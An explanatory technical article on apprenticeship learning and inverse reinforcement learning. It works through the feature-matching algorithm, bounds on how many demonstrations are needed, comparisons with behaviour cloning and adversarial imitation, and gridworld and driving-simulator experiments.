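# Apprenticeship learning from a few demonstrations: how many are needed, what it costs, and how it compares with other inverse reinforcement learning methods

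## Learning a goal from an expert's behaviour

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine-learning methods by which a computer learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it well. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Someone first has to specify what earns reward, and that is often the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, in which a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to say how much weight each of these should get. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating good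 driving is easier, but an expert's time costs money, so it matters how few recordings are enough.

### A driver on a short street

Most of this research models step-by-step decisions as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function and a discount factor.

In a simple example, a car drives along a street of four cells in a row. The state is the cell the car is in, the actions are left, right and stay, and every move succeeds. Each step spent in cell 4, the driver's garage, earns a reward of 1, and each step elsewhere earns 0. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ.

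A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The driver's policy is to go right as far as the garage and then stay. The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards. From cell 1 the car needs three moves to reach the garage, so the return is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + … = 7.29. No policy has a higher return, so this one is optimal.

A demonstration, or expert trajectory, is one recorded run of the expert's behaviour, such as "cell 1, right, cell 2, right, cell 3, right, cell 4, stay". It contains the states and usually the actions, but not the rewards. Some datasets, such as video, contain only the states.

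### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

Behaviour cloning uses such recordings directly. It fits a policy by supervised learning, treating each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer. On the street it would produce a small table: right, right, right, stay. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) lists among its advantages that it takes little computation and needs no model of how the environment works. Its weakness is that a small error puts the car somewhere the expert never went, where the policy has no example to follow, and further errors accumulate.

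Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first infers the expert's goal, then works out how to act. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner can then use the reward to work out a policy, including for states missing from the recordings. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. Cloning teaches the robot to turn right at a particular junction, while IRL might teach it to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference that still applies at junctions the expert never crossed.

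Apprenticeship learning, in the narrower sense of the term, aims to find a policy that earns about as much as the expert's under the expert's own unknown reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the usual way to do this, so it is a mistake to compare the two as rival algorithms. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm includes an IRL step, but they said that it need not recover the true reward, because their guarantee is about the policy. Other people want the reward itself. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) mentions a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse, rather than to build a robot that runs like one.

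Researchers use the term "apprenticeship learning" loosely. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, list it as another name for imitation learning, including behavioural cloning, and Abbeel and Ng's introduction does the same. Gammelli and colleagues use it only for Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose there is a café in cell 3, and r is the reward for each step spent there. The driver still goes straight to the garage. What is r?

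The café's reward could be any number between −9 and 1. Above 1, the driver would park at the café permanently. Below −9, the driver would lose more reward by passing the café than the garage provides, and so would never set out. The optimal policy is the same throughout this range, so more demonstrations of it would not narrow the range. Amin and Singh give a gridworld version, in which an agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Only x may be rewarding, or a second square y may carry a smaller reward, with the agent passing through y whenever that doesn't lengthen its path.

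Worse, a reward of zero everywhere also fits. A reward fits if the expert's action is worth at least as much as every alternative in every state, and when nothing earns a reward, all actions are worth the same. Any reward that fits will also still fit if it is multiplied by a positive number or if the same constant is added to every state. Amin and Singh regard these last two changes as a matter of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars.

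A less obvious change is called potential shaping. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued changes of this kind and proved which of them cannot be ruled out even with unlimited data.

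This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the aim is only to find a good policy, the learned reward just needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. Every r between −9 and 1 meets that test. A reward of zero everywhere fails it because it makes every policy optimal, including one that only reverses up and down the street.

Two learners that fit the same recordings perfectly can behave differently when the environment changes. If the garage closes, a learner that settled on r = 0.5 parks at the café, while one that settled on r = −5 keeps well away from it. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when rewards may depend on where a move leads, the data may place no limit at all on the learned reward wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones.

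Watching an agent in different environments can also reveal more about its reward. Amin and Singh showed that if an experimenter can rearrange the environment freely and watch the agent in each version, the number of versions needed to determine the reward (apart from its units) grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. They also simulated a 10-by-10 maze with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. When they watched the agent in only one maze, their best estimate of the reward, over 100 random mazes and ten settings of a standard IRL rule, was still wrong by more than 5 on its worst square. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolved the ambiguity in the reward for a class of randomised experts, given demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

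### Choosing among the rewards

Most learners see the expert in only one environment, so they have to choose among the reward functions that could explain its behaviour. Zare and colleagues sort the usual methods for choosing into those based on margins, maximum entropy and Bayesian inference.

Margin methods choose a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores clearly better than the alternatives. Ng and Russell's rule adds up, over all states, the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best, then subtracts a penalty for large rewards. In the street example, with the garage's reward fixed at 1, the gap in cell 3 is 0.9(1 − r). This gap and the total both grow as r, the café's reward, falls, so maximising the gaps alone would make the café's reward strongly negative. Only a large enough penalty brings r back to zero, so the result depends partly on the penalty chosen.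 Later versions let the expert score worse than some alternatives but penalise this, because an imperfect expert may be optimal only under a trivial reward.

The other two groups start from a model of an expert who makes mistakes. The common one is the softmax, or Boltzmann-rational, model:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions b. β sets how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. In cell 3, with a worthless café, Q is 9 for right, 8.1 for stay and 7.29 for left. With β = 1 the driver picks these actions 63%, 26% and 11% of the time, and with β = 5 the driver goes right 99% of the time.

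Under this model, the expert's mistakes are informative. Raising the café's reward to 0.5 increases the chance of staying in cell 3 from 26% to 33%, so an expert who stays there a little too often probably values the café. A zero reward would make all three actions equally likely, so a handful of runs would rule it out. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited data and a known β determine the reward except for potential shaping and moving reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average. This precision depends on the assumed form of the errors, and they caution that human demonstrations rarely follow it exactly.

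Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applies a similar idea to whole runs. Describe each run τ by its discounted feature totals f(τ), where a feature is some measurable property of a state, such as being in the garage. Many probability distributions over runs have the same average totals as the expert's. The method takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that assumes least beyond those averages. When moves have certain outcomes, its form is

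p(τ) ∝ exp(w · f(τ))

where w holds the reward weights. Runs with equal reward are equally likely, and likelihood rises exponentially with reward. The learner then picks the w that makes the recorded runs most probable.

For environments with chance in them, researchers prefer a variant based on causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. It keeps the softmax over actions but replaces Q with a "soft" version:

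Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q(s′, b)) ]

The Boltzmann formula calculates each action's value as if the expert will always choose the best action afterwards, whereas the soft version accounts for randomness in the expert's later choices.

Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidate reward functions and weights each one. It starts with a prior probability for each reward function and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded actions under that reward, usually calculated with the softmax formula. Suppose r = 0 and r = 0.5 are the only candidates and are equally likely at first. Seeing the driver stay in cell 3 once changes their probabilities to about 43% and 57%. The resulting posterior gives both an answer and a measure of its uncertainty. However, Zare and colleagues note that in the classical methods, each sample from the posterior requires solving an entire Markov decision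 process, which has confined these methods to small problems.

### What counts as few, and what counts as matching

"Sample-efficient" has two meanings in this literature, and papers do not always specify which one applies. It can mean that a method needs few expert trajectories to reach a given performance (demonstration efficiency) or that the learner needs to take few steps in the environment (interaction efficiency). Behaviour cloning requires no steps in the environment, but it depends on how wide a range of situations the demonstrations cover. IRL methods typically alternate between revising the reward and retraining the policy, and Zare and colleagues name the large amount of interaction this requires as one of the field's two main difficulties. When Abbeel and Ng analysed how many samples their algorithm needs, they counted only expert trajectories and treated reinforcement learning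 as a subroutine.

Whether the number of demonstrations or the amount of practice matters more depends on the task. With a fast simulator, the learner can practise easily, and the expert's time is the main constraint. With a real car, practice can be dangerous. Some methods need both. DAgger, an extension of cloning, lets the learner drive and then asks the expert to label the states it reached. Trajectories also vary in length, so "five demonstrations" may mean fifty recorded decisions or five thousand.

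"Matching" the expert often means earning the same return as the expert under the true reward. An experimenter can compute this only where the true reward is known, as in a simulation. Abbeel and Ng reported their gridworld results this way, as a fraction of the expert's performance. If the expert is mediocre, matching it doesn't show that the learner performs well.

Other comparisons use a policy trained on a reward that a human specialist designed by hand. This policy may perform better than the expert, or worse if it learns to exploit loopholes in the reward. It also has an advantage if the same reward is used to measure success.

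In the strictest sense, learning a goal means recovering the reward itself. Amin and Singh measure the error by rescaling the true and learned rewards to run from 0 to 1, then taking the largest difference in any state. Suppose the driver's café is really worth 0.5 and the learner settles on −5. After rescaling, the learner's values for cells 1 and 2 are off by 0.83, but its car still makes the same moves to the garage as the driver's.

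## The feature-matching algorithm and the number of demonstrations its proof requires

Abbeel and Ng did not have to identify the expert's own reward, because their learner looks for a policy that earns about as much as the expert under every reward in a large class. The class contains all rewards that are weighted sums of known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1, called features, that describe state s, and w is a list of k weights. The designer supplies the features, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something, but doesn't have to supply the weights. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

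The central quantity is a policy's feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Suppose the street has two features, being in the garage and being at the café. For the driver who goes home from cell 1, the feature expectations are 7.29 for the garage, as in the earlier example, and 0.9² = 0.81 for the café, which the car passes after two moves. Since the weights w stay the same throughout a run, the expected return of any policy π is w · μ(π).

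The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by summing the discounted features in each demonstration and averaging these sums. This estimate requires the demonstrated states but not the actions.

### How the algorithm runs

The learner builds up a list of policies, one per round:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin. In symbols, t = max_w min_j w · (μ_E − μ(π_j)).
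3. If the margin t is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the IRL step. It guesses a reward that would explain why the expert did not behave like any policy on the list. Each policy is a point in a k-dimensional space, and the weights point towards the expert from the nearest mixture of the listed policies. A support vector machine, a standard classification method, solves the same problem when it finds the widest gap between two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler "projection" version, which keeps a single point. Each round, it moves that point along the line through it and the newest policy, to the spot closest to the expert.

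When the algorithm stops, it returns the whole list of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or the learner can calculate the mixture closest to the expert. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start of each run and uses it throughout. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies, but the learner has to store the whole list until it has worked out which ones to use.

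For simplicity, Abbeel and Ng assume that the reinforcement learning in step 4 finds the best policy exactly. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025), which develops a version for quantum computers, also analyzes the case where it doesn't. The paper's limit on the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/(ε² − ε_RL), where ε_RL is the error of the reinforcement learning step. To match the expert to within ε = 0.1, that error must therefore be below 0.01.

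### Why a wrong reward does little harm

Suppose the learner has found a policy π whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's, and let w* be the expert's true weights. The difference between their returns is

|w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the weight vector's Euclidean length is also at most 1. The argument doesn't use the weights that the learner guessed along the way, which only helped it find policies.

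The argument also doesn't assume that the expert is optimal. If the expert drives badly, the learner will match the bad driving.

Two rounds of the algorithm on the street example show how it works. Suppose the café is worth as much as the garage, so the true weights are 0.5 each. Parking at either earns the same return, and the driver tosses a coin each morning to choose. The expert's feature expectations are then halfway between those of always parking at the garage and always parking at the café, at 3.645 for the garage feature and 4.455 for the café feature.

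| Round | Weights (garage, café) | Margin | Best policy for those weights | Its feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | Stay in cell 1 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.63, 0.77) | 5.76 | Park at the café | (0, 8.1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 3.65 | Park in the garage | (7.29, 0.81) |
| Stop | – | 0 | – | – |

In round 1 the only policy on the list is at (0, 0), so the weights point from there to the expert. These weights make the café worth more than the garage, and the car also reaches the café sooner, so the best policy parks at the café. Mixtures of the two policies now cover the line from (0, 0) to (0, 8.1). The closest point to the expert on that line is (0, 4.455), which matches the expert's café total but includes no time in the garage. Round 2 therefore puts all the weight on the garage, which produces a policy that parks there. An even mixture of the café and garage policies matches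 the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops.

Both guesses at the reward were wrong. The first rated the café above the garage, and the second gave the café no value. Even so, the resulting mixture of policies is the same coin toss the driver uses. The projection version is slower in this example, and its running point is still 1.63 from the expert after the same two rounds.

### Deriving the demonstration bound

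The analysis so far assumes the exact value of μ_E. In practice, the learner estimates μ_E from m demonstrations, so the estimate will have some error. Abbeel and Ng's second theorem gives a number of demonstrations that keeps this error small enough, and its derivation has four steps.

Multiplying each feature total by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1, because the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), reached when the feature equals 1 at every step. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2 exp(−2τ²m).

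Second, there are k features, so the chance that any of them is off by more than τ is at most 2k exp(−2τ²m).

Third, the proof splits the permitted loss ε in two, half for the estimate and half for the algorithm's stopping rule. If the error in every feature is at most ε/(2√k), the Euclidean distance is at most ε/2, so the proof sets τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k).

Finally, require the chance of failure to be at most δ and solve for m:

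m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

This matches the expression in the theorem, where log is the natural logarithm. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 1, the first factor is 2,000 and the logarithm is 5.99, so about 12,000 demonstrations are enough. For ε = 0.1, about 1.2 million are enough.

With γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10, so ε = 1 allows a loss of a tenth of this limit. That fraction equals ε(1 − γ), and the bound depends on the discount factor and the tolerance only through this product. Longer tasks therefore don't need more demonstrations if the permitted loss grows in proportion. Dividing the fraction by ten multiplies the number of demonstrations required by a hundred.

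These numbers are impractical for a method whose appeal is that demonstrating is easy. But the theorem proves only that this many demonstrations are enough, and does not rule out learning from fewer.

### Why far fewer can be enough

In the coin-tossing driver example, with two features and ε = 1, the formula gives 1,753 demonstrations, far more than the learner needs. The learner only has to estimate how often the driver goes to the café. An error of 14 percentage points in that share lowers the return by at most 1 under any weights in the class, and about 50 demonstrations are enough to estimate the share that closely 95% of the time.

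Reserving half the permitted loss for the stopping rule multiplies the number of demonstrations the proof requires by four, and using the Euclidean distance as an intermediate step doubles it. Most of the remaining excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which has to cover every possible distribution, and from allowing a feature total to vary by 10 between runs when here it varies by 7.29. Even so, a coin toss between two extremes is nearly the worst case. If a driver always goes home and every move succeeds, every recording is the same, so one demonstration gives the feature expectations exactly.

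Abbeel and Ng's own experiments also used far fewer demonstrations than the bound. The first used a 128-by-128 gridworld, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, each with its own feature, and gave about a tenth of the regions a positive reward. For 64 features and an allowed loss of a tenth of the largest conceivable return, the bound is about 100,000 demonstrations. On average over 20 grids, their learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations.

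Abbeel and Ng compared the algorithm with three simple forms of cloning. One copied the expert's action in every cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere, and it needed far more demonstrations than the algorithm did. The other two learned a single rule for each region. They did better at first but never matched the expert, because one rule per region cannot describe good behaviour. The algorithm could generalise from few demonstrations because a reward can be much simpler than the policy it leads to. It did better still when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which regions had any reward.

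This test favoured the learner in two ways. The learner knew the environment's transition probabilities and could solve for the best policy exactly. The reported score is also for the policy on its list that did best under the true reward, which a learner in practice couldn't use to choose a policy.

The second experiment used a driving simulator. One of the two researchers gave a single two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles, such as avoiding collisions or hitting as many cars as possible. For the 15 features used, the bound gives about 19,000 demonstrations. After 30 rounds, a person looked through the policies and picked one. Abbeel and Ng reported that the learner reproduced every style.

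The match was closer for some styles than for others. The careful driver never crashed, and the learned policy had a collision score of 0.0001. The aggressive driver had a collision score of 0.117 and spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, whereas the learned policy scored 0.133 and spent 32% of the time there. The experiment had no true reward, so nobody can say how much such differences reduce performance. Each style's single demonstration also held more data than the term suggests. It contained 1,200 recorded states, in which the same situations came up repeatedly, so its averages were much steadier than those of one short run would be.

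### Doing better than the expert

The inequality that protects the learner from doing much worse than the expert also stops it from doing much better. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this upper limit by treating the problem as a game. One player chooses a policy and the other chooses the weights. The first tries to beat the expert by as much as possible, and the second tries to prevent it:

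v* = max over policies, min over weights, of w · μ(π) − w · μ_E

The weights must now be non-negative and add up to 1, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad, though not how good or bad. The value v* is never negative, because the first player can always match the expert. It is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature. The learner is guaranteed to earn at least the expert's return plus v*, minus ε.

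Their algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did poorly compared with the expert, and repeats. The output is an even mixture of all the policies found. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

Syed and Schapire compared the game method with Abbeel and Ng's projection method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. When the expert drove fast and ignored other cars, the projection method matched the expert's 1.1 collisions per second, while the game method learned to drive just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly while trying to crash and leave the road. The projection method copied this behavior, but the game method learned to drive at medium speed without colliding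 or leaving the road.

It got the same result with no expert. So the designer's knowledge of which features were good can explain the good driving in the second case, without the demonstrations. If the designer isn't sure which features are good, Syed and Schapire advise including each feature along with its negative. This makes v* zero, so the method goes back to imitating the expert.

The game formulation also changes the demonstration bound, to

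m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where ε′ is at most a third of ε. The factor k has gone. It came from converting the error in each feature into a Euclidean distance, which isn't necessary: when the weights add up to 1, the error in the return cannot exceed the largest error in any one feature. For 64 features and a tenth of the largest return, the count falls from 100,000 to about 14,000. For 10 features it hardly changes, from 12,000 to 10,800, because dividing ε by three costs a factor of nine. Adding the negatives of all the features pushes it back above 12,000.

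After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believed that the same analysis applied to the projection method, and they did not present this as an advantage of their own algorithm. If they were right, the factor k comes from how Abbeel and Ng wrote the proof and is weak evidence of how many demonstrations their method needs. Bounds for other approaches, including cloning, depend on different quantities.

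All these counts assume that the learner knows how the environment works or can practise in it, which is partly why the feature-matching method needs few demonstrations. Syed and Schapire also sketched the case where the learner must estimate the transition probabilities from the demonstrations alone. The required number of demonstrations then grows with the cube of the number of states. For the 128-by-128 gridworld, the leading term exceeds two trillion demonstrations even at ε = 1, before including the logarithm and any hidden constant.

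### Removing the loop

Both algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaces the whole loop with one linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear.

The unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure x(s, a), which is how often, with discounting, a policy takes action a in state s. Any set of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy if it obeys a conservation rule for every state:

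visits to s = probability of starting in s + γ × visits that lead into s

Feature totals are linear in x, so the program can find the x that maximizes B, the smallest margin across all features by which x's total exceeds the expert's. This is the same game as before, but a standard solver can solve it in a single run. The probability of each action in a state is then that action's share of the visits to the state.

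This also removes the random draw between policies, since the answer is a single policy. Syed and colleagues showed how to convert any mixture into a single policy by averaging the occupancy measures. For the coin-tossing driver, the conversion gives a policy that drives to the café and then, at each step, leaves for the garage with probability 1/11. Its feature expectations are still exactly 3.645 and 4.455, but the expert spent each day in one place or the other, while this driver stays at the café for a time and eventually leaves. Matching the features therefore preserves the return under any weights but doesn't necessarily preserve the behaviour.

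Syed and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 95% of the expert's return in gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's. On the 128-by-128 grid, the linear program took 80 seconds and the fastest version of the game method took 308. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, they took 11 and 1,128 seconds. The researchers gave every method the expert's exact feature totals, so these experiments don't show how many demonstrations each method needs.

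The linear program ran faster than the game method but found a worse policy when the expert was mediocre. In a driving test, one expert drove as fast as possible but carelessly. Averaged over 10,000 random choices of true weights, this expert's return was 8.25, compared with 8.84 for the linear program's policy and 9.83 for the game method's. The order was the same for two other experts. No policy could drive faster than this expert, so the best possible B was zero. Every policy that matched the expert's speed and did no worse on the other features was then an equally good solution, so the solver would not necessarily return one of the better ones.

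### Adding a prior belief about the cost

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, dropped the list of features altogether. In their version, every state-action pair has its own cost (a negative reward), and the designer supplies a rough guess ĉ at the whole set. The learner chooses the costs c that minimise

α ‖c − ĉ‖² + (the expert's total cost under c − the lowest achievable total cost under c)

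The second term is zero if the expert is optimal under c. The number α sets the weight of the guess relative to the demonstrations. With α = 0, a cost of zero everywhere would be a perfect answer, so the guess is needed to narrow the choice of cost, as a restricted set of features does in the earlier methods.

They tried this on a shop that can hold 15 items and sells about 10 a day. The true values were 3 to order an item, 0.5 to store it and 15 for its sale price. The expert acted as though storage cost 8, and so kept too little stock. The designer guessed 4 for ordering, 2 for storage and 14 for the price. From the expert's behavior and the designer's guess, the learner arrived at 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. Its policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two items.

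The learned costs are much closer to the guess than to the expert's beliefs, so the guess probably accounts for most of their accuracy. When Junca and Leiva made the guess progressively worse, the learned costs also moved further from the true ones. In a gridworld, a guess that marked a random half of the obstacles and goals improved the learned costs, but too large an α made the learner ignore obstacles in places the expert rarely visited. Junca and Leiva left open how to choose α.

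Their method doesn't establish how many demonstrations are enough either, because it assumes that the learner can draw unlimited samples from the expert's occupancy measure.

### When the features are wrong

The other methods all take the features as given, and no number of demonstrations will make up for a missing feature. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, if even the best weighted sum of the features differs from the true reward by ε_R in some state, the bound on the loss grows by 2ε_R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.05 adds 1 to the bound, which equals the entire tolerance in the 12,000-demonstration example.

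Including every possible feature to be safe can make the guarantee useless. Abbeel and Ng point out that a learner with a separate feature for every state-action pair can represent any reward, but their guarantee requires the weights to add up to at most 1. On the 128-by-128 grid, a reward of 0.5 in half the cells would need weights that add up to about 4,100. The limit on the learner's loss would rise by the same factor, to far more than the expert could ever earn.

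The scale of each feature matters for a similar reason. Suppose the designer records a collision as 0.01 instead of 1. Its true weight must then be 100 times larger, but the algorithm still stops when the distance in feature expectations is small, so the learned policy can crash far more often than the expert. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, identified this as a hidden assumption in Abbeel and Ng's method.

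Neu and Szepesvári compared Abbeel and Ng's method with their own, which adjusts the reward weights until the resulting policy picks the same actions as the expert. They used 10-by-10 gridworlds with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps each, and scored each method by the squared difference between its action probabilities and the expert's. With the correct features, Abbeel and Ng's method had an average error of 0.047. The error rose to 0.070 when Neu and Szepesvári mixed and rescaled the features, keeping the true reward a weighted sum of them, and to 0.247 when they added random noise to the features. The best version of their own method stayed below 0.02 throughout.

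That comparison is a little unfair to Abbeel and Ng's method, whose guarantee concerns the return, because a policy can earn as much as the expert's while choosing different actions. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the average error in both the original and noisy cases. Still, all the methods were given the same demonstrations, and the noise hurt Abbeel and Ng's the most.

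Even with a very large number of demonstrations, the learned policy can be much less safe than the expert's. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) gave the algorithm 10,000 demonstrations in an 8-by-8 gridworld with some unsafe cells. The algorithm's four features measured closeness to the two best and the two worst cells. The learned policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, compared with 24.6% for the expert's policy.

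Zhou and Li blame the lack of bad examples, since none of the demonstrations entered an unsafe cell. Ten thousand random runs of the expert's policy would have included roughly 2,500 that did, so the demonstrations were not the independent, unfiltered runs that the bound requires. The tolerance may also have contributed. They used γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, and a single step in an unsafe cell changes a feature total by at most 1, so two policies can match within this tolerance and still differ greatly in how often they enter unsafe cells.

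To fix this, they checked each learned policy with software that calculates its chance of reaching an unsafe state. If the chance was too high, the learner received examples of the failures and searched for weights that would steer it away from them. With a limit of 20%, the final policy's chance was 19.0%, and with a limit of 5% it was 4.2%. But someone first had to specify the unsafe cells, which brings back part of the work of writing a reward by hand.

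## Theorems on cloning, matching and reward recovery compared

Abbeel and Ng's bound gives a number of demonstrations sufficient for feature matching, but it doesn't show whether behaviour cloning would need more. Later theorists mostly study this question for runs of a fixed length H, with no discounting and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the largest possible return is H. The loss is the expert's expected return minus the learner's. The answers differ widely, mainly because the theorists make different assumptions about the expert and what the learner knows.

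### How small errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of an H-step run and earns nothing from its first mistake onward. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) use this case in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* to explain compounding error. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and loses H − t + 1 steps of reward. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most εH². With ε = 0.001, the learner loses on average 4.9 steps of reward on a 100-step run and 18.8 on a 200-step run, so doubling the length almost quadruples the loss.

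How large ε is depends on how often the learner meets a state for which it has no example. Rajaraman and colleagues consider S states and let the expert follow a different rule at each step, so an example from step 3 doesn't help at step 4. If the expert visits a state at some step with probability p, all m demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The product p(1 − p)ᵐ is at most 0.37/m for any p. Summed over the states, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar one is therefore at most S/m. Putting this in place of ε gives a loss for cloning of at most about

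S H² / m

They also proved that, without more information, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor in every environment. Their hard case has one common state, many rare ones and a dead end. Each rare state occurs with probability 1/(m + 1) per step, so the demonstrations miss many of them, and a wrong action traps the learner in the dead end. Practising in the environment while asking the expert what to do, as DAgger does, doesn't help in this case. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the upper bound rises only by a factor of log m.

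A learner that knows the transition probabilities can do better, because it can work out where an action would lead even in a state the demonstrations missed. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert wherever it has an example. In the remaining states, it chooses actions that bring its occupancy measure close to the expert's. If the expert is deterministic, the loss is at most about the smaller of

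H √(S/m) and S H^1.5 / m

For 20 states and a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest return, the two sets of bounds give these numbers of demonstrations, leaving out constant factors:

| Length of run | Cloning | Learner that knows the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 200,000 | 2,000 |

Knowing the environment removes the dependence on length here because the permitted loss grows with H. For a fixed loss of one step's reward on the 100-step run, the number of demonstrations is 200,000 without knowledge of the environment and 20,000 with it. The 2020 paper left open whether a better algorithm could reduce H^1.5 to H. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) showed that no algorithm can do so in environments with three or more states.

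### Why matching can work with one demonstration

Even 2,000 demonstrations is far more than some learners need in practice. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*. They studied adversarial imitation, a descendant of feature matching that replaces the fixed list of features with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The discriminator's output serves as the reward. In their version, the learner ends up with the policy whose occupancy measure at each step differs least from the one in the demonstrations.

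They first trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to hop for 1,000 steps. With one demonstration, cloning fell short of the expert's return by 2,543 on average and adversarial imitation by 33. With ten demonstrations, the shortfalls were 1,397 and 7. With one demonstration, cloning did about as well as adversarial imitation over 100 steps, but over 2,000 steps it fell short by 6,241, while adversarial imitation matched the expert.

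The explanation uses a simplified environment in which mistakes are fatal, as a fall is for Hopper. In every good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to another good state, while any other action earns nothing and leads to a dead end.

The smallest example has two good states, runs of two steps and two demonstrations. Half of all runs start in state 1 and half in state 2, but both demonstrations happen to start in state 1. One stays there and the other moves to state 2. The cloned policy has no example for a run that starts in state 2, so it picks one of two actions at random. It therefore loses the reward for both steps in a quarter of runs, an average loss of 0.5. The matching learner also has no example, but it can calculate that the wrong action would put it in the dead end at step 2, where neither demonstration goes, so it avoids that action and loses no reward.

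The same reasoning works backwards through a run of any length. Only the last step has no later step to reveal the right action, so the learner loses at most one step's reward:

loss ≤ about min{ 1, √(S/m) }

This holds for any number of states and any H, even with a single demonstration. In a test with 20 states, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, the matching learner fell 0.71 short of the expert, while cloning lost 998.87 of a possible 1,000.

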